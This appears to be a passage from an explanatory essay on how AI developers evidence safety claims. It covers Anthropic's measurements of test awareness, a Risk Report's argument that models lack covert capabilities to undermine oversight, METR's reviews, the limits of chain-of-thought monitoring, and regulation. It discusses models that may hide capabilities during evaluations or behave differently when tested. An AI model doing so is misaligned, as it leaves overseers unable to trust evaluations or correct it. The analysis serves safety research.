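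Test awareness is one property that can change between versions. Anthropic has an AI investigator use interpretability tools to review transcripts of its behavioural audits. Another model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how far Claude internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect an important choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 32% of transcripts scored 6 or higher for Claude Opus 5, compared with 43% for Mythos 5.2.

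The post complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how test awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Readers can see that many of the audit results may be misleading, but they can't correct for this without an estimate of the effect. Anthropic could produce one by repeating the steering experiment it ran on Sonnet 4.5.

### What Anthropic's Risk Report rests on

The August Risk Report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, with evidence up to 15 July 2026. Its argument about misalignment resembles a safety case. Anthropic separates known misalignment from two kinds of unknown misalignment, one that appears across many situations and one that appears only in particular contexts. It estimates the risk from each by multiplying the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent.

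Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. If they lack this ability, then observing no sabotage is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic accepts, as Mowshowitz notes, that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

The evidence for the claim comes mostly from behavioural evaluations. According to Mowshowitz, the models did poorly in these at reasoning without writing it out, at keeping things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving selectively. But a model with strong covert capabilities might have hidden them during the evaluations. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's evidence from natural language autoencoders provides some reassurance about this.

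Evidence from the models' internals therefore helps support an important claim, but the safety argument doesn't depend on a complete account of the network. None of Anthropic's eight main claims is that people have examined or understood all of either model. Anthropic lists as limitations that test awareness may be more common than it believes, and that misalignment in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims implied that the risk from the pathways it covered was very low, but Anthropic rated it as low, rather than very low, to allow for uncertainty.

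The results for Mythos 5 may not apply to Mythos 5.2, which can do more without writing out its reasoning.

### What outside reviewers accepted

METR reviewed the misalignment chapter in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

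Reviewers who have only a written report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but they can't repeat the inspection or plant faults in the model to measure how many the inspection misses.

A reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion without accepting the argument for it. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations.

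Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks it is too early to focus on verifying companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that the claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it. For transparency tools, that could include the faults planted to test them, the faults they missed and the parts of the model that nobody examined. Once the planted faults were public, developers would need new ones for a fair test.

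### What monitoring can add

A developer who can't show that an inspection was complete might rely on monitoring to catch what it missed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends further investment in monitoring written reasoning, alongside other safety methods. But it acknowledges that such monitoring, like every other known oversight method, lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed.

In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) used 25 expert interviews, a literature review and their own analysis to identify the properties of current AI systems that oversight depends on and how those properties could be lost. AISI expects the quality of oversight to determine how far people can trust systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

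A safety case should therefore state the conditions under which each monitor works. If a monitor depends on the model writing out difficult reasoning, the developer could regularly test how well the model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and decide in advance what score would mean the monitor is no longer reliable. For a probe, the developer could check after each round of training whether the model still represents the relevant property the same way.

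### What laws and codes require

Stanovsky and colleagues reviewed major efforts to regulate AI, including the EU's AI Act and an executive order by US President Joe Biden, and found only general descriptions of how to test AI scientifically. The order, for example, called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" without defining them. They also found no acknowledgement of the interpretability problem, let alone a rule that accepts evidence from a model's internals as sufficient proof of safety. Their review dates from January 2025, so it doesn't cover newer laws and codes.

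The AI Act also requires developers to disclose information about things like training data and network architecture. Stanovsky and colleagues consider this useful for oversight but say it doesn't solve the underlying problem, because people can know how a developer built a model without knowing why it produces a particular answer.

Barez and colleagues would let developers deploy AI without complete transparency if they met rigorously defined practical thresholds, except in cases such as high-stakes uses. Stanovsky and colleagues propose requiring people to approve AI systems' decisions in high-risk uses unless there is a major technical advance. For low-risk uses, they would require developers to define the failure modes and tell users clearly that nobody can fully prevent them. A medical chatbot would presumably count as high-risk, so a doctor or pharmacist would have to approve each dose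 it recommended, even if its developer had inspected the model and found nothing wrong.
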